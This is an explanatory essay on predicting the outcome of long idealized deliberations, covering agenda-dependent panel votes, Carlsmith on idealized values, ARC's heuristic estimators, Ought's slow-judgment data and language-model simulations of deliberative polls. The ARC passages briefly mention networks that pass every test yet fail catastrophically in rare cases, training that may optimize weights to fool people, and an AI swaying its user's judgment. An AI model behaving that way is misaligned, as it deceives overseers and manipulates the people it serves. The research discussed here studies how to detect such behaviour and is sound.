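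| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four | yes | yes | yes |
| Four | yes | no | no |
| Four | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the middle claim is read as "they don't, or we should settle space", each member's views are consistent, but the majority opinions contradict each other. Suppose the panel takes the claims one at a time, and if its earlier decisions imply an answer to a claim, that answer overrides the vote. If the panel considers settlement last, the verdict is yes, because it has already accepted two claims that imply it. If it considers settlement first or second, it votes no by eight to four and must then go against its majority opinion on one of the other claims. The verdict is yes in two of the six orders and no in the other four.

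Christian List's *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* (2004) studies procedures in which earlier decisions constrain later ones. In these procedures, the order of decisions can affect the outcome only if the decision maker's initial opinions violate certain standards of rationality. List shows that the strong form of this dependence arises exactly when the opinions are inconsistent, as the panel's majorities are. A weaker form arises when the opinions are consistent but leave out something that follows from them. Under some conditions groups can't avoid this dependence on order, and whoever sets the agenda can exploit it.

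Letting the panel reopen old questions might not help. Every consistent set of answers to the three claims includes at least one answer that eight members reject, so the panel could keep revising its decisions forever.

### Carlsmith on the choice of procedure

If the description of the panel includes the agenda, the panel's output is still a definite fact, but it is harder to say why that agenda should have any authority. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) raises this question about individuals in *On the limits of idealized values*. He considers the view that you should value whatever an idealized version of you would value. On this view, uncertainty about your values can look like logical uncertainty about the output of a procedure you have already adopted. Carlsmith doubts that people have adopted one. Someone's choice of procedure might depend on which books they read first, or even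 on what they had for breakfast.

Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure. The first gives the idealized person all the facts, but the facts don't determine how to resolve a conflict between two things the person wants for their own sake. The second uses the person's actual opinions about how to reflect, but these may also conflict, and the person might regret them after more thought. The third uses the opinions they would have after reflecting. This is circular, and the test is too easy to pass, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could well approve of the brainwashing. The reflection also has no obvious stopping point. If ten copies of a person could think for a thousand years, Carlsmith asks, why not a hundred copies, or a billion years?

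Carlsmith allows that many procedures might converge, or at least agree on some questions. For example, he thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would devote his resources to eating bricks. Where the procedures agree, an agent doesn't need to choose among them. In the discussion below *On the limits of idealized values*, he called the extent of convergence an empirical question, but guessed that individual deliberation would be fairly sensitive to where it starts.

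One reader, who had sketched a reflection process in 2012, agreed that idealization doesn't work as a definition of what is good but defended it as a heuristic. People could take "little baby steps", beginning with obvious improvements such as removing the risk of extinction, and let the people at each step judge the next. The reader conceded that even these steps involve value judgments, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Carlsmith thought it reasonable to defer to this version. It would also make estimation easier, because the agent could estimate the result of one short step and learn from the actual outcome before estimating the next.

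Another reader suggested treating the view as a placeholder until people understand morality better. Carlsmith had once thought of it that way but become sceptical that "just do your idealization procedure" refers to anything well defined. He concluded that people can choose how much authority to give the results of various procedures, and that making these choices is part of forming their values.

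### One output or a spread of outputs

An agent could respond to this indeterminacy by estimating the spread of outputs across many procedures. If every order of the panel's three votes counts equally, the share of yes verdicts is 1/3, and further computation won't change it. The agent could instead estimate the output of one fully specified procedure, such as the panel with settlement last on the agenda. Completing the computation would then always bring the estimate to 0 or 1.

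The same estimate can justify different actions in the two cases. Suppose the agent's estimate is 0.5 and it must choose between A and B. If it is unsure what one particular panel would say, it should give up as much as 2 units to find out, as in the parity example. If it already knows that exactly half of the agendas lead to yes, and it counts them equally, A is worth 5 and B is worth 6, so it should choose B and stop computing. But counting the agendas equally is a value judgment, and the reflection was supposed to make such judgments.

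Specifying a single procedure gives the agent a definite fact to estimate, and a record of similar procedures could show whether its estimates are calibrated. But someone who can predict the verdict each agenda would produce can choose the verdict by choosing the agenda. Drawing the agenda by lot before anyone makes predictions would prevent this, but whether the panel answers yes or no would then depend on the draw.

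## The Alignment Research Center's estimators for computations that are not run

Since 2022, Christiano and other researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have been trying to define programs that estimate the result of a computation from arguments about it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call such a program a heuristic estimator in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. It takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no answer until somebody supplies a valid proof, it always returns a number, even with no arguments.

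Like Eisenstat's prior, a heuristic estimator should return the same number for the same set of arguments in any order. This doesn't help the agent that stops after ten speakers, because ten critics and ten defenders supply different arguments. The estimator's main attraction is that it needs no record of finished deliberations. Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor would give weight to a kind of argument only after that kind had predicted well. Thousand-year panels have no such track record. A heuristic estimator should instead respond to what an argument shows about the computation being estimated.

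### Guessing that two things are unrelated

Suppose you want to estimate how many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, lie between 10,000 and 10,100. By the prime number theorem, about 10.9 per cent of numbers that size are prime. If you know nothing about how *x* being prime affects the chance that *x* + 2 is prime, you can treat the two as independent and multiply their probabilities. This gives 0.109 × 0.109 ≈ 0.012, or about 1.2 pairs per hundred numbers. This step is called the presumption of independence. Without an argument connecting two quantities, you estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages.

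Arguments can then revise the guess. A prime this large is odd, so *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other known connections lower that chance, but the combined effect raises the estimate by about 30 per cent, to roughly 1.6. The range contains four pairs, starting with 10,007 and 10,009. That is high but not alarming, because four or more pairs would turn up about 7 per cent of the time if they fell at random with an average of 1.6.

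The same method fails badly for primes one apart. Its initial estimate is again 1.2 pairs, but there are none, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Applied to all numbers, it gives probability 1 to the false claim that infinitely many such pairs exist. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The probabilities cover chance, such as finding four pairs instead of one or two, but not the possibility that somebody will notice a connection that overturns the calculation. The definition of a heuristic estimator doesn't require its estimates to be calibrated.

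For example, suppose a panel endorses a plan only if two committees approve it, and each committee approves 30 per cent of plans. Under the presumption of independence, the panel is estimated to endorse 9 per cent of plans. If both committees rely on the same report, the true figure could be as high as 30 per cent. An agent that acts on the 9 per cent estimate has no measure of how likely it is to discover a shared source like this.

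Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, and know of no estimator with all six. One is linearity, which requires the estimate of a sum to equal the sum of the estimates. This rules out taking the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds. If nobody can prove anything about two yes-or-no facts, that method gives probability 1/2 to each of their four combinations, for a total of 2 instead of 1.

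They deliberately left steady improvement off the list because a valid proof can move the estimate away from the answer by chance, as in the small exact models. They also think that someone looking for misleading arguments would usually find them.

### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78,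 the exact sum.

The estimate approaches the answer unevenly as the digits are included in order. The expected error in the table is the error that would be typical if the remaining digits were random.

| Digits proved | Estimate | Actual error | Expected error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90 | 12 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 91 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 77.5 | 0.5 | 10.4 |
| 16 | 90 | 12 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 78 | 0 | 0 |

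After seven proofs the estimate is almost exact, and after sixteen it is as far off as it was at the start.

Write G(*Y* | Π) for the estimate of a quantity *Y* from a set of arguments Π. The property called iterated estimation is

G(G(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = G(*Y* | Π′), whenever Π′ is part of Π.

Suppose an estimator has the proof for √101, and we ask it to estimate what it would return if it also had the proof for √102. The answer is 90, which somebody could find by processing the second proof. Without that proof, the estimator should return its current estimate, 90.5. It must be impossible to predict from the arguments already in use whether a new argument will raise or lower the estimate. Ideal reasoners obey the corresponding rule for expectations, and logical inductors obey it approximately in the limit, but this estimator must obey it exactly for every set of arguments.

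A second property, error orthogonality, is

G((*Y* − G(*Y* | Π)) × G(*X* | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π.

The first factor is the error that remains after the estimator has used all the arguments in Π. The second is its estimate of some other quantity *X* from some of those arguments. Given any part of Π, the two should be uncorrelated. Let *X* be the digit for √101. If Π includes the proof of that digit, the estimate of *Y* already accounts for it, so the digit doesn't help predict the remaining error. If Π omits the proof, the estimate of *Y* stays at 90, which tends to be too low when the digit is high and too high when it is low. The average product is then 8.25, the variance of a random digit. If an estimator were given the proof and still returned 90, its estimate could easily be improved.

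Error orthogonality and ordinary algebra give the same identity as in the small exact models. By the estimator's own estimates, more arguments therefore never make it less accurate on average, although those estimates can be wrong, as they were with the cancelling considerations.

### Trouble with the definitions

Christiano and colleagues report two difficulties. The first is that an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation by a trick. When asked to estimate G(*Y* | Π) from the smaller set Π′, it could detect the form of the question and return G(*Y* | Π′), which meets the definition even if the estimator doesn't treat arguments sensibly. They leave open whether the trick would still work for an estimator that also had to satisfy linearity and respect proofs. The second difficulty is that both properties concern the estimator's estimates of its own output, so they give someone designing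 an estimator little guidance on what it should return for a simple sum or product.

They also tried replacing the estimator's own judgment with an average over a specified collection of problems. An estimator is self-accurate if, across the collection, its errors are uncorrelated with its estimates. The forecaster who didn't know about the cancelling considerations would fail this test. Halfway through those deliberations, the estimate is the running sum *S* and the true total is 0, so the error is −*S*. The error times the estimate averages −50, and the forecaster's estimates would be more accurate if they were all multiplied by 0.

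Requiring accuracy created other problems. One test case was estimating the average product of many correlated quantities that follow bell curves. Even with only two partial calculations, finding the exact weights that combine them best is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical puzzle.

The other test case was the permanent of a square grid of numbers. You calculate it by choosing one number from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for every possible choice. Different presumptions of independence give three quick estimates, and the weighted combination of them that passes the accuracy test is easy to calculate. But for a three-by-three grid with one 1 and eight 0s, it gives an answer slightly below zero, even though the permanent of a grid without negative numbers can't be negative. A more natural combination,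 which multiplies two of the estimates and divides by the third, is never negative for such grids but fails the accuracy test.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute, partly because the choice of a collection of problems seems arbitrary. Kosoy's optimal estimators have the same weakness when the question is about one panel. The 2024 paper ends without a formal property that its authors find satisfactory.

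It also leaves open what to do about cherry-picked arguments. Someone who proves only the four largest of the twenty digits (9, 9, 8 and 8) moves the estimate from 90 to 106, although the answer is 78. Perhaps the estimator should detect the selection, or people should judge the quality of arguments before supplying them. One suggestion is to penalize an argument for every computation it presents, which would favour short explanations over long lists of partial results. This could help people find good arguments, but it would not stop bad ones from skewing the estimate.

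### Competing with random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete goal, adopted in 2025, of outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks. The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. ARC hopes to do at least as well by analysing the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it transforms an input.

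Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives his own view of its programme in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. He states an average-case form of the Matching Sampling Principle, a conjecture that for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator performs at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. Winer admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition, but it usually means that the estimator never relies on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC wants such estimators because a network might behave well in every test and still cause a catastrophe in some rare situation.

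The best evidence for the principle concerns multilayer perceptrons, networks that repeatedly multiply a list of numbers by a grid of weights and apply a simple function to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) choose the weights at random, hold them fixed, and estimate that particular network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

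Let *n* be the width, the number of values in each layer, and let ε be the typical error one is willing to accept. Sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs, and each takes about *n*² operations, for a total of about *n*²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs about *n*/ε² operations, a factor of *n* fewer. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, when ε² is at most roughly 1/*n*². It also assumes that the function applied to each value is a polynomial, an assumption they expect to be able to relax.

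They tested the method on networks of width up to 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. At width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method does less well when measured by running time, because some minor steps are slow in the current code.

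The method's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. In one test, the method used about as much arithmetic as running the network 5,695 times. An event with a probability of one in 570,000 would almost never appear in a sample of that size, but the method estimated probabilities that small with a relative error of under 30 per cent.

### Following a distribution through the layers

These results come from a method called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

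The calculation starts with the cumulants of the input and works out the cumulants of each layer in turn. Multiplying by the weights changes them according to an exact rule. The method approximates the function applied to each number by expanding it as a series of polynomials and keeping only some of the terms. It tracks cumulants up to some order *K* and ignores nearly all the rest. The first-order cumulants of the last layer are the estimate of the average output.

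A tiny network shows the effect of leaving out higher-order cumulants. It takes two independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve and replaces any negative number with 0. It then subtracts the second result from the first and outputs the difference, or 0 if the difference is negative. After the first replacement, each number has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so their difference has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.682. If the difference followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.329. The true average is 0.282, and a correction based on the fourth-order cumulant brings the estimate to 0.313.

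Bell curves fit much better in a wide network, where each number is a sum of many contributions. Wu and colleagues show that the squared error shrinks roughly as 1/*n*^*K*, so tracking one more order reduces it by roughly another factor of *n*. The covariance between two different numbers in a layer is typically small, around 1/√*n*, so ignoring its higher powers does little harm. But the variance of a single number doesn't shrink with width, so the method has to separately treat terms that involve the same number more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this treatment, along with another correction, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

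### Liouville's function and the unseen half of a deliberation

Winer illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with the Liouville function λ(*i*). Counting repeats, it is +1 if *i* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so λ(12) is −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the positive integers up to 2^30 (about 1.07 billion).

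Suppose somebody checks 1,000 random numbers and finds 480 values of +1 and 520 of −1, for a sum of −40. The sampling estimate divides this sum by the number of values checked, giving −0.04. The mechanistic estimate divides it by 2^30, the total number of values, giving about −0.00000004. It starts from the guess that the values average 0 and that any two of them are unrelated, so the 1,000 checked values replace the guess of 0 for those numbers and leave it unchanged for the rest.

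If the values of λ behave like coin tosses, the true average typically differs from 0 by about 0.00003. The mechanistic estimate has an error of that size, while the sampling estimate has a typical error of about 0.03, a thousand times larger. Mathematicians have proved that the average of λ approaches 0. However, Winer notes that the assumption that the values are unrelated is unproven, though it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

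The mechanistic estimate can also be much worse than one from sampling. If λ is replaced with a function that is −1 for multiples of 4 and +1 for all other numbers, the true average is 0.5. Sampling 1,000 values would typically come within 0.03 of this, but an estimator that started from the same two assumptions would return about 0.0000005. Winer responds that when such assumptions fail, there is some argument that would show why, and people can supply it as advice. Here the advice would be that only multiples of 4 give −1, and the estimator would then return 0.5 without checking any values.

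An agent has the same choice when it sees only the first half of a deliberation. Suppose a panel has weighed 50 of its 100 considerations, with 30 for and 20 against, so the running sum is +10. The total will be about +20 if the unseen considerations resemble the seen ones, and about +10 if they average to a prior guess of 0. The table gives the average squared error of each method at the halfway point for four kinds of deliberation.

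| How the considerations behave | Unseen steps resemble seen ones | Unseen steps average to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent and evenly balanced | 100 | 50 |
| Independent, each +1 with probability 0.7 | 84 | 442 |
| Last 50 cancel the first 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Last 50 repeat the first 50 | 0 | 50 |

Extrapolating from the steps already seen gives a poor estimate when an early lean is an accident, and a worse one when the panel spends the second half of the deliberation answering arguments from the first half. Relying on the prior guess also gives a poor estimate if the guess leaves out a real lean in the panel. Advice could correct either method. For example, if somebody showed that the panel always finds a reply to each argument, both methods would give the correct total of 0.

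Extrapolating from a truncated reflection also lacks the usual justification, which is that the cases were chosen at random. One can calculate λ(*i*) for a random *i*, but has to calculate the panel's first 499 years before the 500th. The observed steps are therefore always the earliest ones, and panels may well raise different kinds of argument early and late. The mechanistic estimate doesn't need random selection, because it doesn't treat the checked cases as representative.

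The early steps could also be chosen to mislead. Winer accepts learning from samples when the question is what data the world will produce, such as how often people ask an AI for homework help. He rejects it for the network because training has optimized the network's weights to look good to people, and may even have optimized them to fool people. A panel's agenda could be suspect for the same reason, since whoever sets it can choose what comes first.

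### From random networks to one panel

Cumulant propagation needs a distribution of inputs. If the input is a single fixed list of numbers, all its cumulants above the first order are zero, and carrying the first-order cumulants through the layers is the same as running the network. The thousand-year panel has one fixed starting state *x*, so applying the method would mean running the deliberation. Avoiding this would require replacing *x* with a distribution over similar panels, and the result would be an average for those panels.

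Using less computation than sampling is also a lower standard than the agent needs, because sampling runs the network many times. Even the simplest version of cumulant propagation takes roughly as many operations as one run, and the proven advantage over sampling begins only when there is enough computation for about *n* runs. This is useful to someone who wants a precise average and has enough computation for thousands of runs, but the agent needs an estimate that takes less computation than one run.

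A simulated panel would also differ from the networks in these experiments, which had random weights and at most twelve hidden layers. Even with one layer per day, the panel would have 365,000 layers. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, and their guarantees don't extend to trained networks, whose weights have structure. When they used the method to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, it worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the small network's weights stopped being random during training.

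ARC plans to handle structured computations by giving the estimator their structure as advice. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it also receives the history of how training or selection produced the weights. If so, it could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without running any games. The method needs the history because a finished program's code may not reveal how it works. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. ARC therefore wants to watch a network's training and record each new piece of structure as it appears.

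This part of the plan is much less developed than the work on random networks. In the Alignment Research Center post, Winer says that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. ARC is still extending the easier cases. It has developed methods for other averages involving random products, and it has launched its White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the estimators for random networks. Advice about a panel would be harder to find, since people would want a thousand-year deliberation mainly because they can't foresee which arguments will matter.

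An application that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2024 comes closer to the agent's problem. Suppose people trust a slow network that takes too much compute to run on a new input, and have a fast network that gives similar answers on the training inputs. They would first look for arguments that explain why the two agree. They would then run only the fast network on the new input, and give the heuristic estimator those arguments and a record of the fast network's calculation to estimate the slow network's answer. The estimate would follow the fast network's answer if the reason for agreement still applied, but could differ if it didn't.

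If the panel takes the place of the slow network, an agent could use a quick predictor of the panel's verdict and discount the prediction where the reason for trusting it no longer holds. For example, the predictor might match short panels because both leave out anything beyond the next century. An estimator that used this explanation could discount the prediction for a question about the distant future. This is only a proposal so far, because nobody has built a heuristic estimator that can use such explanations.

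The plan also needs a function for the estimator to estimate. Winer wants a well-defined one that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, though he allows it to be too slow to run in practice. The result of an idealized deliberation would qualify. But he says ARC has recently spent very little time on what to align to, and he considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. The two current approaches he names are deferring to the user's actual future self and deferring to the model's guess about an idealized one.

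In the version of the second approach that Winer finds most plausible, there is no grand committee, and the AI would keep its user safe and help them learn about the world according to their current preferences. It would defer to the user's future self on hard questions that the user can't answer yet. The deliberation would then be part of the user's real life, as in Christiano's newer formulation, so the AI could affect its outcome. Winer thinks that getting the AI to improve the world by the user's eventual judgment, instead of influencing that judgment, is an unsolved technical problem. He suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could be used to train a model to follow either approach, but he doesn't expect anyone to be able to test this for years.

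## Predicting slow human judgments from quick ones

A quick predictor of a panel's verdict has to learn from examples, and examples of long deliberation are slow to collect. To need fewer of these examples, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, planned to combine many quick answers from real people with a few careful ones, and to train algorithms to predict the careful ones. The group worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at Ought, an organisation that looked for ways to use machine learning in deliberation.

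Ought's project on predicting slow judgments gives the example of a student who wants video lectures recommended by somebody who has checked their facts. A video site learns mostly from clicks and likes, which take seconds. If a proper check takes five hours, nobody can collect a million of them. Clicks are still somewhat informative, because a lecture with no sound looks bad both after thirty seconds and after five hours. The project's web page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describes quick answers as noisy labels, meaning training examples that are often wrong but easy to collect in bulk.

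The group was also motivated by AI safety. They thought building a system to imitate human decisions was promising only if the system imitated decisions people make after careful thought. Ought wanted the predictions to stay calibrated on unfamiliar questions, so that a system could detect when its predictions were unreliable and refer the question to a person.

The plan assumes that somebody who stops thinking early has a rough version of the answer they would have reached. Evans and colleagues thought this was true of many real problems, but conceded that someone doing a long calculation might have no idea of the answer until the end. The parity of the panel's considerations is one such case.

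### Blue whales and politicians

The group built a web app called ThinkAgain with two main kinds of question. In Fermi comparisons, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi's rough estimates, participants judge whether one quantity is smaller than another. An easy one is whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. A harder one is whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between a clock's hands at 1:45, is below 15 million. Moscow has over 12 million people, so any angle above two degrees makes the answer no. Noticing this takes a few seconds, much less time than working out the angle (142.5 degrees). Participants could not look anything up.

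The other questions came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. Participants judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The correct answer was the verdict of PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers.

Each person gave three probabilities for each question. For Fermi comparisons, they had 15 seconds for the first, a further 60 for the second and a further 180 for the third. For political statements, they had 30 seconds, then a further 90 and a further 360. They could stop early, and they aimed to minimize their squared error.

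More than 800 volunteers, recruited mainly through social media, gave about 25,000 judgments. The Fermi data contain 18,577 judgments on 2,379 questions, and the political data contain 7,974 on 1,769 statements. Only a third of these are slow, so the average Fermi question has about 2.6 slow answers and the average political statement has about 1.5.

### How much a few more minutes changed

People often started at 50 per cent and moved towards 0 or 100 as they thought, and they seldom revised a quick answer that was already confident. Their slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped.

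*Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides for a 2017 workshop, describes an earlier pilot with paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The pilot had 500 questions of each kind and four deadlines per question.

| | Fermi | Political statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest and longest total time | 5 and 320 seconds | 20 and 540 seconds |
| Accuracy at the shortest time | 59% | 56% |
| Accuracy at the longest time | 79% | 65% |
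| Answers that crossed 50% in the second, third and fourth periods | 13%, 13%, 6% | 12%, 11%, 5% |
| Squared error with more time | tended to fall | tended to rise |

As people work on a question, their squared error can rise even as they become more accurate, because they also become surer. Omar, who always answered 50 per cent, scored 0.25. Someone who always answers 0 or 100 per cent and is right 65 per cent of the time scores 0.35, which is worse. The same person would score about 0.23 by claiming only 65 per cent confidence in the side they favoured. On political statements, a few minutes of research apparently raised people's confidence by more than their accuracy justified.

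The political statements also show how a deliberation can look settled when it isn't. By the last period only 5 per cent of answers crossed 50 per cent, and even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds. But the fact-checkers' verdict, which Evans and colleagues say one could treat as an especially slow judgment, still differed from the slowest answers 35 per cent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because fact-checkers have skills that the participants lacked. Most participants also used much less time than they had, so their opinions may have stopped changing because they were no longer working on the question. An agent observing a truncated reflection would have to rule out the same explanation before treating a period of little change as convergence.

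### Training on the cheap answers

The algorithms had to predict *h*(*q*, *u*, slow), the probability that person *u* gave for question *q* at the last deadline. Their score was the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the ones people gave, on answers held back for testing. Whether those answers were correct did not affect the score.

The group hid most of the slow answers from the algorithms to imitate a shortage of them. Under heavy masking, only 3 per cent of the question-and-person pairs available for training kept their slow answer. For each test case, the group also removed the person's medium answer to that question and, 80 per cent of the time, their quick answer. The algorithms therefore had to rely mostly on other people's answers to the question and the person's answers to other questions.

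Several of the methods came from collaborative filtering, which film sites use to predict a viewer's ratings from those of similar viewers. Nearest neighbours finds similar patterns of answers and bases its prediction on them. Matrix factorization describes each person and each question with a few numbers, which it combines into a prediction. Two neural networks did something similar but also used the order of each person's answers. A Bayesian regression fitted a line to everybody's answers to a question over time, without using the question's wording or who gave each answer.

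| Mean squared error | Political, all slow answers | Political, 3% kept | Fermi, all slow answers | Fermi, 3% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Neural network, straight-line change | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
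| Bayesian regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Told the truth, predicts full confidence in it | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Told the truth, predicts people's average answer | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The gains are modest. Guessing 50 per cent every time misses by about 37 percentage points (the square root of 0.137). The best algorithm reduced this to 35 points for political statements and 31 for Fermi comparisons. Roughly two-thirds of this advantage, measured in squared error, remained when the algorithms had only 3 per cent of the slow answers, which is the most encouraging result for noisy labels.

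The last two rows show how far a person's conclusion can be from the truth. A predictor that knew every correct answer, and assumed people would be certain of it, did much worse than one that always guessed 50 per cent. Predicting the average answer people give to true statements or to false ones, whichever applied, worked better but removed only about a fifth of the error. So even an agent that knew whether humanity should settle other star systems might predict the panel's verdict badly.

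The comparison leaves out a useful baseline, which is to use the person's quick answer as the prediction of their slow one. Without it, we can't tell how much any algorithm improves on assuming that more thinking changes nothing.

### Why the data made a poor test

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be good for testing predictions of slow judgments. When quick and slow answers are nearly the same, an algorithm can do well by copying the quick ones, so a good score is weak evidence that it can predict the effects of deliberation. They advised others to choose tasks that need more thought and research, and where each extra bit of work improves the answer slightly, because people won't keep going if the next minute is unlikely to help.

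Collaborative filtering needs people who differ in stable ways, but the typical participant answered only five questions of a given kind. With so little data per person, the group couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally good. They recommended collecting far more answers from each person, adding practice questions and removing ambiguous ones. The answers were also not very informative, because many were close to 50 or 100 per cent. Ratings or written reviews would be more informative, though harder to predict.

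The algorithms made almost no use of the content of the questions, which is the most serious problem for an agent that hasn't yet run its panel. An algorithm that relies on other people's answers can't make a prediction about a question nobody has answered. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, the language models of the time fit the training examples too closely to be useful on new ones. The group suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with quick answers only, or choosing a task where existing language models already do well. A current model would have little trouble reading these questions, but the scores in the last row of the table suggest that knowing the answers would not be enough to predict people's slow judgments.

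They also recommended recording the steps of people's reasoning, such as their web searches, and asking questions that are not about facts. They had tried a third task, in which researchers rated how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work. It was the closest of the three to reflection about values, but too few volunteers took part.

### Language models in place of citizens

Deliberative polls resemble the panel more closely than ThinkAgain did. Organizers survey a representative group, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the goal is to reveal what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Each poll therefore provides a quick answer and, days rather than minutes later, a slower one from the same people.

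Few published studies train a predictor on pairs of quick and slow judgments and test it on new polls. Recent studies mostly ask language models to play the participants, then compare the simulated group with the real one. In the most direct test, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They created 498 agents for each of six models, using real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered a survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

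The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Range across the six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First survey | 57.0% | 28.7–89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0–63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6–49.1% |
| After discussion, agents told their respondent's first answer | 59.2% | 43.2–53.8% |

Using the panel's first result as a forecast of its last would have been off by 2.2 points. The simulated debates were off by 10 to 29 points, and all six ended with a majority on the wrong side. Telling the agents their respondents' first answers reduced the error, mostly because the agents then took the side they had been given, but it was still at least 5 points. This was one poll, and its overall share barely moved. A forecast of no change would do worse in polls with large shifts, which are not uncommon.

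The agents changed their minds, but mostly not because of each other. In a control condition, each agent saw only its own earlier statements, and the final shares differed from those of the debates by at most 9 points. In a separate set of debates on other policy questions, groups that started unanimously for, unanimously against or evenly split usually ended close together. On five of seven questions, public opinion was outside the range of the groups' final positions.

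Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their debates were a limited substitute for the real session, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators. The models had also learned the real poll's result, but this doesn't explain the mismatch, because no model came more than 2 points closer to the panel when the experiment used a fictional name for the plant.

An American comparison has similar trouble with the size and direction of changes. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used the before and after answers of 526 voters who met in 2019 for an event called America in One Room. On five questions about the opposing party, scored from 0 to 10, the voters became less hostile by 0.21 points on average. Five language models, released in 2024 and 2025, played voters with the same backgrounds and read briefing materials:

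- GPT-5.1 became more hostile, by 0.50.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B became less hostile, by 1.04, 1.36 and 1.42.
- DeepSeek V3 hardly moved, changing by 0.02 towards hostility.

A forecast of no change would have missed the average shift by 0.21 points. DeepSeek V3 came closest of the five models, missing by 0.23, because it predicted almost no change. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with articles on pasta, gardening and chess, the hostility scores from GPT-5.1 and Gemini both fell by 0.75, more than three times the drop among voters who had actually deliberated. As in the Korean study, the people had discussions that the models' main condition left out, so some of the difference between them may come from this difference in treatment.

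Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, started each agent from the answer a real person gave before discussion. This is close to the 2018 idea of predicting a considered answer from a quick one. Shao compared the agent groups with 100 human groups on a Wason puzzle, a test of logical reasoning. In two analyses designed to make the comparison fairer, agent groups reached full agreement more often than human groups, by about 34 points in one mode and 44 in another. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, whereas the agents almost always took part.

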